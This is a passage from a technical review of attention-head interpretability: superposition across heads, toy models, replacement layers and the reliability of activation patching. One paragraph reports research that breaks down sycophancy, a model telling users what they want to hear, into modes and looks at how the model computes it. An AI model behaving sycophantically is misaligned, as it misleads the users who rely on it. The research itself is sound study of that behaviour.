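The QK circuit explains this. After subtracting the average over all countries or cities, the mean cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it was +0.01. So the head lowers the scores of matching cities rather than raising those of foreign ones, and the softmax shifts attention to the remaining tokens. Changing the head's coordinates changes the size of each cosine but not its sign.

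As in L1H5, this rules out complete merging on the query side, since "France" and "Spain" must suppress different cities. But it doesn't show that French cities share a key. If a key has a cosine of −0.47 with the query, only about 22% of its squared length lies along the query direction ($0.47^2 \approx 0.22$), so the keys for Lyon and Nice can differ in the other 78%.

The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places. In others, a place attended to another place in the same region, with no odd one out. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that only lowers the scores of matches can still attend to a match if nothing else scores higher. This might explain a few of the same-region examples.

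In one puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a", which a person who saw only the tokens couldn't know.

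Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. With "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", its capital, to 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Suppression predicts the low values for Zambia and Lusaka. But the drop from 0.87 to 0.27 for a typical country suggests that something particular to "Ivory Coast" also contributed.

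The researchers conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places, although they couldn't separate it from the rest as cleanly as they separated the three jobs of the line-width head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists three possible reasons why a head is hard to interpret: it may be polysemantic, it may be one part of a circuit spread over several heads, or the analyst may have divided the model wrongly. The evidence on this head doesn't show which of these applies.

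### Why a head can be polysemantic without superposition

When a head keeps two jobs in separate directions, like the names and dates in the first section's example, a later layer can distinguish them using this head's output alone. A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes only a single direction, so if it responds to both poetry and dice, a later layer needs other neurons to distinguish the two. Luger and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity always involves superposition in a neuron but may not in a head.

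Whether the claim about neurons holds depends on the definition of superposition. Luger and colleagues count any case where other neurons are needed as superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* requires more features than dimensions, and gives a counterexample to the claim. A small network can learn to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ using neurons that respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$. Each neuron responds to both numbers, but there are only two features, and a rotation recovers them. The claim about heads holds under either definition.

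Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head involves superposition. The separate clusters in its outputs don't rule it out, because three clusters are easy to tell apart in a space with dozens of dimensions, even one crowded with other features.

### Splitting a head into single-role heads

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test of polysemanticity. For the line-width head, a researcher would look for the weights of three new heads, each of which does one of the jobs, and check that their outputs add up to the original:

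$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{r=1}^{3} \sum_j A^{(r)}_{ij}\, W^{(r)}_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Each new head computes its attention weights $A^{(r)}$ from its own queries and keys. This makes the test more demanding than the experiment on the copy suppression head L10H7, which kept the original attention weights. Each new head's weights must also sum to one, so when the current token is a newline, the head for years must still attend to something, such as a marker at the start of the text for which it writes almost nothing. The line-width head is a convenient candidate because its jobs begin at different kinds of token and so rarely compete for attention.

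Matching the original head's output is not enough, because three identical copies of the head, each with a third of the original $W_{OV}$, would match it perfectly without separating the head's jobs. A single job can also be split, for instance into years before and after 1500. The test therefore needs a check that each new head does only one job, and a reason to stop splitting. If three heads passed that check but left part of the output unexplained, the remainder would be evidence of a fourth job or of some interaction between the three.

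A successful split would also provide evidence about superposition. If a 64-dimensional head splits into three new heads whose outputs need 20 dimensions each, the outputs can occupy independent directions, and later layers can read each job separately. If each output needs 40, some of the directions must overlap.

Existing methods don't perform this test. SAEs on attention outputs and two related methods that Luger and colleagues discuss break a layer's output into single directions. They can separate jobs that use different directions, but they also split a broad job such as induction or succession into many features, as with the 586 features in the two-layer model.

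Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) come closer in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by splitting the weights themselves into pieces. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one matrices that, together with a small remainder, must sum to the original weights. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs few pieces. It also penalises any change in the model's output when the unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output most. Training would therefore penalise the three identical copies, because every input that used the head would need all three. But it also favours pieces that are needed on few inputs, which could split one job into too many pieces. A piece can also span several heads, so the method doesn't count the jobs of any one head.

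Luger and colleagues found the line-width head without much searching and expect there are more like it. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, where researchers can look for other heads whose jobs are distinct enough to split.

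## Single jobs spread over several heads

Splitting a head with three jobs into three new heads works only if the original head does each job entirely by itself. When a job is spread over several heads, a description of any one of them is incomplete, however carefully a researcher tests it. For example, a layer could map every animal to the same vector even though none of its heads does so alone.

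### A prototype that exists only in the sum

A layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. At position $i$, the total is

$$\sum_{h} \sum_{j\le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W^{(h)}_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, and later layers read the stream only after this addition. Suppose that two heads both give all their attention to the same word and write these invented vectors:

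| Attended word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | (4, 0) |
| dog | (2, −3) | (2, 3) | (4, 0) |
| table | (−2, 3) | (−2, −3) | (−4, 0) |
| lamp | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) | (−4, 0) |

Each head alone has a variance ratio $R$ of 2.25, but their sum has an $R$ of 0. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would correctly report that neither merges animals, and would miss that they do so together.

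The result depends on how the two heads attend. If head 1 gives the animal a weight of 0.8 and head 2 gives it 0.2, the layer writes (2, 1.8) for "cat" and (2, −1.8) for "dog", so it no longer merges them. The concept lens can't detect this because it adds up OV circuits without the attention weights. Testing heads separately can also mislead in the other direction. If one head writes (4, 0) for every animal and another writes (−4, 0), each merges animals perfectly, but with equal attention their outputs cancel and nothing about animals reaches the next layer.

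### Whether later layers can separate the heads

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, states a theorem that no linear map applied to the heads' summed output can recover what one particular head contributed. The feed-forward layer can't recover it either, because it also receives the sum.

Taken literally, the theorem is too strong. Suppose two one-dimensional heads write along (1, 0) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional stream. If their sum is (3, 2), the first head must have written (1, 0) and the second (2, 2). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which is a linear operation, always gives the first head's contribution. Cirrincione concedes in a remark that when the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the stream, as they do in BERT and GPT-2, the sum normally determines every head's output. But the sum doesn't show which part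 came from which head, so a later layer needs weights that fit the directions in which each head writes.

A stronger obstacle is that later layers receive the heads' sum only after it has been added to everything already in the stream. In BERT's base version, the 12 heads contribute 768 numbers per token and the existing stream another 768, but the next layer receives only the 768 totals. In the small example, a (1, 0) already in the stream would look exactly the same as one written by the first head.

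This limit applies to the rest of the model but not to researchers, who can record each head's output before the addition. To test the prototype claim, researchers can therefore measure merging in each head separately. But to show that later layers use "this head's animal vector", they need evidence that those layers respond to that vector and not to the total.

### Skip-trigrams that share a first word

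Researchers have mostly used toy models, small networks trained on artificial tasks with known solutions, to study jobs spread over several heads. Anthropic's first such model, from 2023, used skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is A, predict X". All the rules started with the token 0 but had different current tokens and answers.

A head that attends to 0 writes the same vector whatever the current token is, for the same reason that a single head confuses "keep … in mind" with "keep … at bay". Using one head per rule would avoid this, but the model had more rules than heads and seemed to have to overlay the rules, which is why Anthropic called this attention superposition.

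Anthropic later found that a two-head version of the model had learned something simpler:

| Text | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier, current token A | Attends to A, adds to X's score | Attends to 0, writes nothing | X's score rises |
| No 0, current token A | Attends to A, adds to X's score | Attends to A, subtracts the same amount | No change |

The first head always predicts the answer, and the second cancels the prediction when the condition fails. Two heads can handle many such rules, and each head's role can be described in one sentence. Anthropic concluded that its example was closer to building a complex feature from simple ones than to superposition. Even so, a researcher who examined only the first head would report that the model predicts X whenever it reads A, and would be wrong about half of the cases in the table.

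### Five attentional features in two heads

A later model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is built to have more functions than heads. It starts from five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and the target is the output of all five with negative values set to zero. The trained model has only two heads. It receives the five patterns and learns a matrix that mixes them into two, then uses the same matrix to mix the five OV circuits.

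Let $m_f$ be the pair of numbers that sets how much of feature $f$ goes into each head. Multiplying out the two heads' outputs, a step that Anthropic's note doesn't show, gives

$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f\cdot m_g) \sum_j A^{(f)}_{ij}\, W^{(g)}_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the five functions the model should perform. The other terms are errors that move feature $g$'s information according to feature $f$'s attention pattern. These errors vanish only when $m_f$ and $m_g$ are perpendicular, and at most two directions in a plane can be mutually perpendicular. If the five pairs were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, the interference coefficient would be 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the rest.

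Anthropic reports a geometry "strongly reminiscent" of the one in "Toy Models of Superposition", and found that it depended on sparse OV circuits, whose entries are mostly zero. Superposition mostly did not appear with dense circuits. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that a dense circuit spreads each error over every coordinate of the output.

Unlike the skip-trigram model, this one can't be reduced to two heads with simple roles. But it is given the attention patterns and can combine them with negative coefficients. A real head has to compute its pattern from its own queries and keys, and its attention weights are never negative. The model therefore shows that two heads could carry five functions if they could form the necessary patterns, but it doesn't show whether they can form them.

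### A two-head puzzle with a one-head solution

Two researchers outside Anthropic proposed a different source of attention superposition, tasks in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens at once. Their texts contain two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, among noise tokens. At the end, the model has to name which of the ten possible pairs appeared. A model with two heads of five dimensions each learned to do this correctly every time.

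Each head ranks the signal tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one in the text. The two rankings are opposite, or nearly so: 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the second. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends almost entirely to 3 and the second to 4.

1. The first head attends to 3. If 2 had been present, it would have attended to that instead, so the pair must be (1,3), (3,3) or (3,4). It raises the scores of those three.
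2. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, and raises the scores of (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4).
3. Only (3,4) gets a contribution from both.

The head's output for 3 therefore carries information about an absent token. A table of the words the head promotes would list the three pairs but not show why (2,3) is missing. Luger and colleagues point out that studies of single attention links, including their own, can't detect logic that depends on competition between tokens.

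A reader of the proposal objected that one head could solve the task. The head would attend equally to every signal token, and each token would add 2 points to every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. If tokens 3 and 4 appear in the text, the pair (3,4) gets 4 points, (3,3) and (4,4) get 3, and the other pairs get 2 or nothing. If token 3 appears twice, (3,3) gets 6 points and the next-highest pairs get 4. The head needs only four dimensions because it has to distinguish only four tokens. In the reader's view, the trained model had split one simple computation into two halves, whereas superposition in the usual sense requires more features than dimensions.

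One of the two researchers accepted most of this. He had worked out the one-head solution on paper before training anything, and he agreed that interference and distributed computation aren't enough for true superposition. But he pointed out that two one-dimensional heads had also solved the task perfectly. The one-head solution doesn't fit in heads that small, and he thought the model relied on the opposite rankings. This case is closer to the strict definition, because the two heads together write along only two directions and have to cover four signal tokens. But the original write-up is less certain about how such small heads work. Below three dimensions, some models split their attention between tokens instead of ranking them, and the researchers found those solutions much harder to interpret.

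The exchange suggests a test for real models. Before calling a spread-out computation superposition, a researcher should look for a way to rewrite it so that fewer heads, or heads with clearer roles, do the same thing.

### Independent computations in shared heads

A model can also share its heads even when it has enough room. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on sequences jointly generated by several independent hidden processes. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each process, and theory specifies how each estimate should change. The estimates occupy perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, so one might expect each to have its own heads.

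The trained models don't always work that way. Some heads serve one process, some combine with others to serve one, and some contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the generating process, the number of heads and the course of training. The theory fixes only the heads' total contribution to each subspace, which many combinations of heads can produce.

In a hypothetical example with two processes and two heads, head 1 multiplies what it copies into the first subspace by 1.5 and what it copies into the second by −0.25. Head 2 multiplies by −0.5 and 1.25 for the same two subspaces.

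| | Weight on the first token | Weight on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 2's attention | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Combined, first process | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Combined, second process | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Neither head's attention map matches what either process receives. Two specialised heads, one with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9, would produce the same output. The shared version looks confusing but involves no superposition, because there are as many heads as processes and simple algebra can separate the processes.

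The study's remedy is "effective subspace attention", a single number that combines attention weights with OV circuits to give the heads' joint contribution to a subspace. A simple measure of this kind, which may differ in detail from the study's own, is

$$E^{(s)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_s}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(P_s \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W^{(h)}_{OV}\Big),$$

where $P_s$ projects onto subspace $s$ and $d_s$ is its dimension. In the example, it gives the last two rows of the table. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change it, and neither does rewriting a head's values. (It is unrelated to the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues.) The study reports that its measure recovers the predicted computation even where the individual attention maps make no sense.

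Nobody knows a language model's subspaces in advance. Even if a researcher had found an "animal" subspace, a single number per pair of positions would show only how much of it the layer moves and from where, not whether "cat" and "dog" arrive as the same vector.

If many arrangements of heads work equally well, separately trained models should end up with different ones. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared independent training runs and found that heads in the middle layers differed most, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. This is consistent with training fixing the heads' combined output more firmly than each head's share of it, though unstable heads could have other causes.

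### Replacing the attention layer

Researchers can train a new layer that produces the same output from units that are easier to understand, and interpret those units instead of the existing heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* does this with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads, and its replacement has about 6,000, of which only the 64 most active contribute at any position. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction. Its queries and keys keep the full 64 dimensions because accuracy dropped sharply with fewer, and groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same queries and keys.

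Many Lorsa heads have narrow, recognisable roles. One in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when an earlier phrase repeats, and its output comes almost equally from two of the original heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36 + 62 =". The first responds to numbers from 27 to 43, the second to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. GPT-4o explained Lorsa heads and predicted their behaviour about as well as it did for sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa scored higher in six layer-by-layer comparisons and lower in three, with 15 ties.

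In one set of tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa's replacement heads left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and most of these heads never became active.

The paper offers its units as evidence of attention superposition, but it gives two figures for how many are spread over several original heads. The main text says about a quarter. The appendix implies about half, since a single original head accounts for 90% of the output in only about half the units. A quarter of the units need two heads to reach that level, and the rest need three or more.

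Either figure could largely reflect redundancy. Both original heads behind the "you" unit are induction heads that a researcher can recognise individually, so nothing is hidden in their combination. Such redundancy is common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b that show the induction pattern.

### Anthropic's attempts

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described several attempts of their own in *Progress on Attention* (2025), which they asked readers to treat as preliminary. In the most ambitious, they trained a layer of many small heads to copy an existing layer, with a penalty that favours simple QK and OV circuits. In theory, the penalty puts unrelated skip-trigrams in separate heads but keeps an induction head whole. Some of the new heads performed skip-trigrams or what looked like induction, but the results were messy, and the team couldn't overcome the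 training problems.

A simpler method, the multitoken transcoder, learns a set of features (100,000 in this case) and moves each one between positions using that feature's own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. It doesn't try to explain where those patterns come from. To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

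Redundancy could produce much of that gap. Suppose three induction heads with slightly different patterns each contribute a third of the push towards "Potter" after "Harry". One feature that can mix heads can represent all three, while single-head features need one for each head. Yet each head is easy to interpret, so there is no superposition in the sense that matters here. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for why the single-head features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often, which suggests that some individual heads' patterns are mixtures. The team called the comparison moderate evidence for attention superposition.

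They also found signs of jobs spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on the head values of two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. But the team had picked those two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which may well carry the same information.

A final method was meant to explain the attention patterns themselves by breaking each head's scores into products of one query feature and one key feature. It couldn't match the real patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match it did achieve, no matter how many other features the team added.

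### Units with a single output direction

Lorsa heads, multitoken transcoder features and the features of autoencoders on attention outputs each write along one direction. This can gather a job that several heads share into one unit, but it also explains why these methods split induction into many features. An induction head must write something different for each token it copies, so a unit with one output direction can handle only one token or a family of similar ones. Lorsa's catalogue for Pythia-160M includes separate induction heads for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text.

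No other fixed number of directions seems right either. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the heads each feature used, they expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes varied smoothly from small to large.

The restriction has a direct consequence for the prototype claim. A unit that reads along $w_v$ and writes along $w_o$ contributes

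$$f(t) = (w_v^\top x_t)\, w_o$$

for each token, so its outputs for any two words are parallel. If it writes $3w_o$ for "cat", $2.9w_o$ for "dog" and $0.1w_o$ for "table", the cosine similarity between "cat" and "dog" is 1, but so is the similarity between "cat" and "table". Only the size of the output carries information. Finding an "animal" unit in a replacement layer therefore isn't evidence that an original head merges animals. The original head may write the shared animal direction along with several others that tell cats from dogs, and the replacement would assign those to different units.

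### Candidates in real language models

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The year before, an Anthropic team that included several of them had reported "significant evidence" of it. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier evidence was a statistical comparison of thousands of features, while Luger and colleagues were looking for a single worked-out example. The behaviour in such an example would be hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that jointly track line width don't qualify, since each makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues also consider it unclear whether existing toy models capture anything that real heads do.

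One candidate comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published the month before by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues. The paper splits a small language model's weights into rank-one pieces and finds that most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. In layer 1, head 1 is a typical previous-token head and gives about 60% of its attention to the token just before. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and the same query piece and key piece are responsible in all of them. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to use this shared pattern to collect different information, because their OV circuits read from subspaces that overlap no more than random ones would.

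This is good evidence that several heads share one job, but it doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because an ordinary attention map already shows head 1's role. The method favours few pieces per input, which may also bias it toward one piece that covers every head over one piece per head. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens, so it may do little more than direct attention to earlier tokens by default.

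A second behaviour in the same layer comes closer. The same query piece combines with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they direct attention to these boundary tokens in most of the heads. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 to nearer ones, and head 3 to a smaller set that Bushnaq and colleagues found less clear. No single head covers all the distances, but each head's share is still fairly easy to describe. Nobody has yet traced how later layers use the combined result.

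*Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026) separates sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, into three modes. The mode with the most compact encoding in the residual stream has no dedicated attention head. Adding its main directions to the stream reproduces nearly all of the behaviour, but the model computes it with general-purpose heads. A clear direction in the stream therefore doesn't imply that any one head is responsible for it. A researcher who finds a clean "animal" direction after a layer still has to show which heads wrote it, and whether any of them would have written it alone.

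## Interventions on activations and what a success proves

To show that a particular head supplies an "animal" vector and that later layers use it, a researcher has to change what the head writes and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Such experiments avoid much of the trouble with coordinates, but their results can match a hypothesis that is wrong.

### Patching a whole head and patching one direction

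*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with an example about landmarks. Suppose a model reads "The Colosseum is in", but we replace one component's activation with the one it had on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

When the component is a head, the patch replaces its whole output $h_B$ with $h_A$. Rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors together, and rewriting the head's values in another basis changes neither, so the patched model gives the same answer in any coordinates. But the patch moves everything the head writes at that position, including the results of any unrelated computation.

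Subspace patching moves only a chosen part. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched output is

$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\, v ,$$

which keeps everything perpendicular to $v$. In the residual stream, the result doesn't depend on the coordinates as long as $v$ rotates with the stream. In a head's value space it does, because the head-space symmetry doesn't preserve right angles. For example, patching from the value (1, 1) into (0, 0) along (1, 0) gives (1, 0). An equivalent version of the head might add each value's second coordinate to its first. The direction is still (1, 0), but the patch now gives (2, 0), which is also (2, 0) in the old coordinates, so it moves the value twice as far. It is therefore safer to patch a direction in the head's output than in its values.

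How a researcher obtains $v$ matters more. They can derive it from the weights of the layers that read it, or train it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the predicted answers. The training objective depends only on those answers, so DAS can return any direction whose patch produces them.

### The dormant pathway in two dimensions

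Suppose a component writes (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "table". The first coordinate distinguishes animals from furniture, but no later layer reads it. A later layer reads the second coordinate and would treat a negative value as a sign of furniture, but that coordinate is zero for every word. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

Patching from "table" into "cat" along either axis does nothing. Along the first, the change has no reader, and along the second, there is no difference to transfer. The diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ behaves differently:

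1. The projection on $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for "table" and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for "cat", a difference of $-\sqrt{2}$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (−1, −1).
3. Adding that to the vector for "cat" gives (0, −1).

The later layer now reads −1, and the model behaves as if the word were a piece of furniture, as the researcher predicted. But the component never passes this information on in an ordinary run. Patching the whole activation reveals the problem, because it gives (−1, 0) and the later layer still reads zero.

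Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is largest when $v$ combines the two directions equally, as it does here. Training a direction to maximize the effect can therefore produce such a combination.

They found a case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Dahiya and Blondin, in which the right answer is the name that occurs once. Earlier work had shown that a few heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute almost nothing. They used DAS to find one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite order and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A result above 100% means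 that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, an output matrix next turns 3,072 numbers into 768, discarding at least 2,304 directions. Most of the effect depended on a part of the trained direction that this matrix discards, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The team could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so the effect depends little on anything the layer learned. In the residual stream, where the next step is computing the queries of three later heads, all three patches had similar effects.

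Heads are less prone to this problem because $W_O$ maps a head's 64 numbers to 768 and normally loses no information. But a direction $v$ trained in the full 768-dimensional stream can point partly outside the space that the head writes to, and patching along it would add something the head could never produce. Restricting $v$ to the head's output space prevents this. Even then, $v$ could still combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that the head normally leaves at zero, so patching the head's whole output remains a useful check.

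### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary along many directions that later layers ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to be perpendicular to all of them.

Their main example is a tiny network from the original paper. For an input $x$, it computes the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The third coordinate obviously carries the signal, but Wu and colleagues calculate that it fails the check in the second row of the table. Keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output, a patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 1.8 instead of 5.

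The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than 1, and the paper uses it at that length although the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is exactly 5. According to a footnote in the paper, rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes it. Even with rescaling, the check doesn't distinguish the supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the same part after the same step and so passes too. A network with one output reads only one direction, and every patch along that direction succeeds. GPT-2's output matrix reads 768 directions, so the check has a real chance of failing there.

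Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer's activations with the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful enough to rule out such a rotation.

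Wu and colleagues also object to how the original paper measured success. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The comparable figure in one of their earlier studies was around 85%. The 46.7% figure measures a relative change, so a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would already count as about 50%. The original paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three shifts of this size would change the prediction.

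Their criticism of a second experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues also changed GPT-2 XL's answers about facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they trained a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, places and templates.

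Wu and colleagues also found that about 4% of answers flipped, so the two teams agree on the main measurement but disagree about what the feed-forward layer contains. The layer could hold two signals about the names, which cancel each other until the patch separates them, or it could hold no usable signal until the patch creates one. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second reading. They argue that almost any feed-forward layer between two communicating components should contain a direction like the patched one, and that it would be surprising if all of those layers took part in the communication.

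Commenting on the exchange in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A direction that lets a researcher predict and control the model is useful even if the model never uses it in ordinary runs. But the claim that later layers use a head's animal vector is about ordinary runs, so a successful subspace patch alone can't establish it.

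### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can pass every test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "either input but not both"; another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough to check exhaustively which method it used.

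They first searched for every part of the network that computes XOR by itself and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the recorded activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that respond to patching exactly as an algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

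The median number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Between two and five neurons per layer, it rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks at once, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than these networks do, but nobody can list the alternatives in a model of that size. The team did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

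These results cast doubt on some parts of the prototype claim more than others. We can test whether a head writes nearly the same vector for "cat" and "dog" by measuring the distance between the two outputs, which is the same whichever algorithm we use to explain the head. But competing explanations may fit what the vector contributes to later layers, as they did for the logic gates.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

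*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. An alignment map translates between internal states and variables. In DAS, the map is an orthogonal matrix, so it only chooses a set of perpendicular directions.

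Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs lead to the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
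- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If each input produces a different hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer from that state and choose a state that makes the network output that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

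Sutter and colleagues were often able to learn flexible maps in experiments. They tested Pythia models against an algorithm for the same kind of name task. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. This goes further than the theorem, because a random model can't solve the task. But one algorithm for a simpler task, which copies the first input and computes the answer from it, stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

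With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved as the model's performance did. Allowing only linear maps therefore addresses this problem fairly well, but it doesn't address the other two, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations without training a map. Linearity is also an assumption about how models store information, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are not linear. For a head's output, the architecture gives the assumption some support, since later heads and feed-forward layers begin by applying a matrix to the normalised stream. A feature that only a non-linear map can find may still affect the model through several neurons together.

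### Interpretable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders pick directions without being told which behaviour to look for, so a recognisable "animal" feature might reflect something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on the residual streams of trained Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights.

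For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 sampled features, then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores were near chance. In the smaller models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, so the scores are sometimes informative.

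Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers, whereas features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to "cat" is easy to explain, but it does not merge different animals. Anyone who cites an autoencoder feature in support of the prototype claim should therefore report how many different animals activate it and whether a random copy of the model has a similar feature. The random copy serves as a control, as a random projection does for clusters in a head's output.

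### Swapping a head's output within a class

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a way to test a claim without searching for a direction. In this method, a hypothesis about a model specifies which activations can be replaced with their values from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. The researcher makes those replacements and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research first applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

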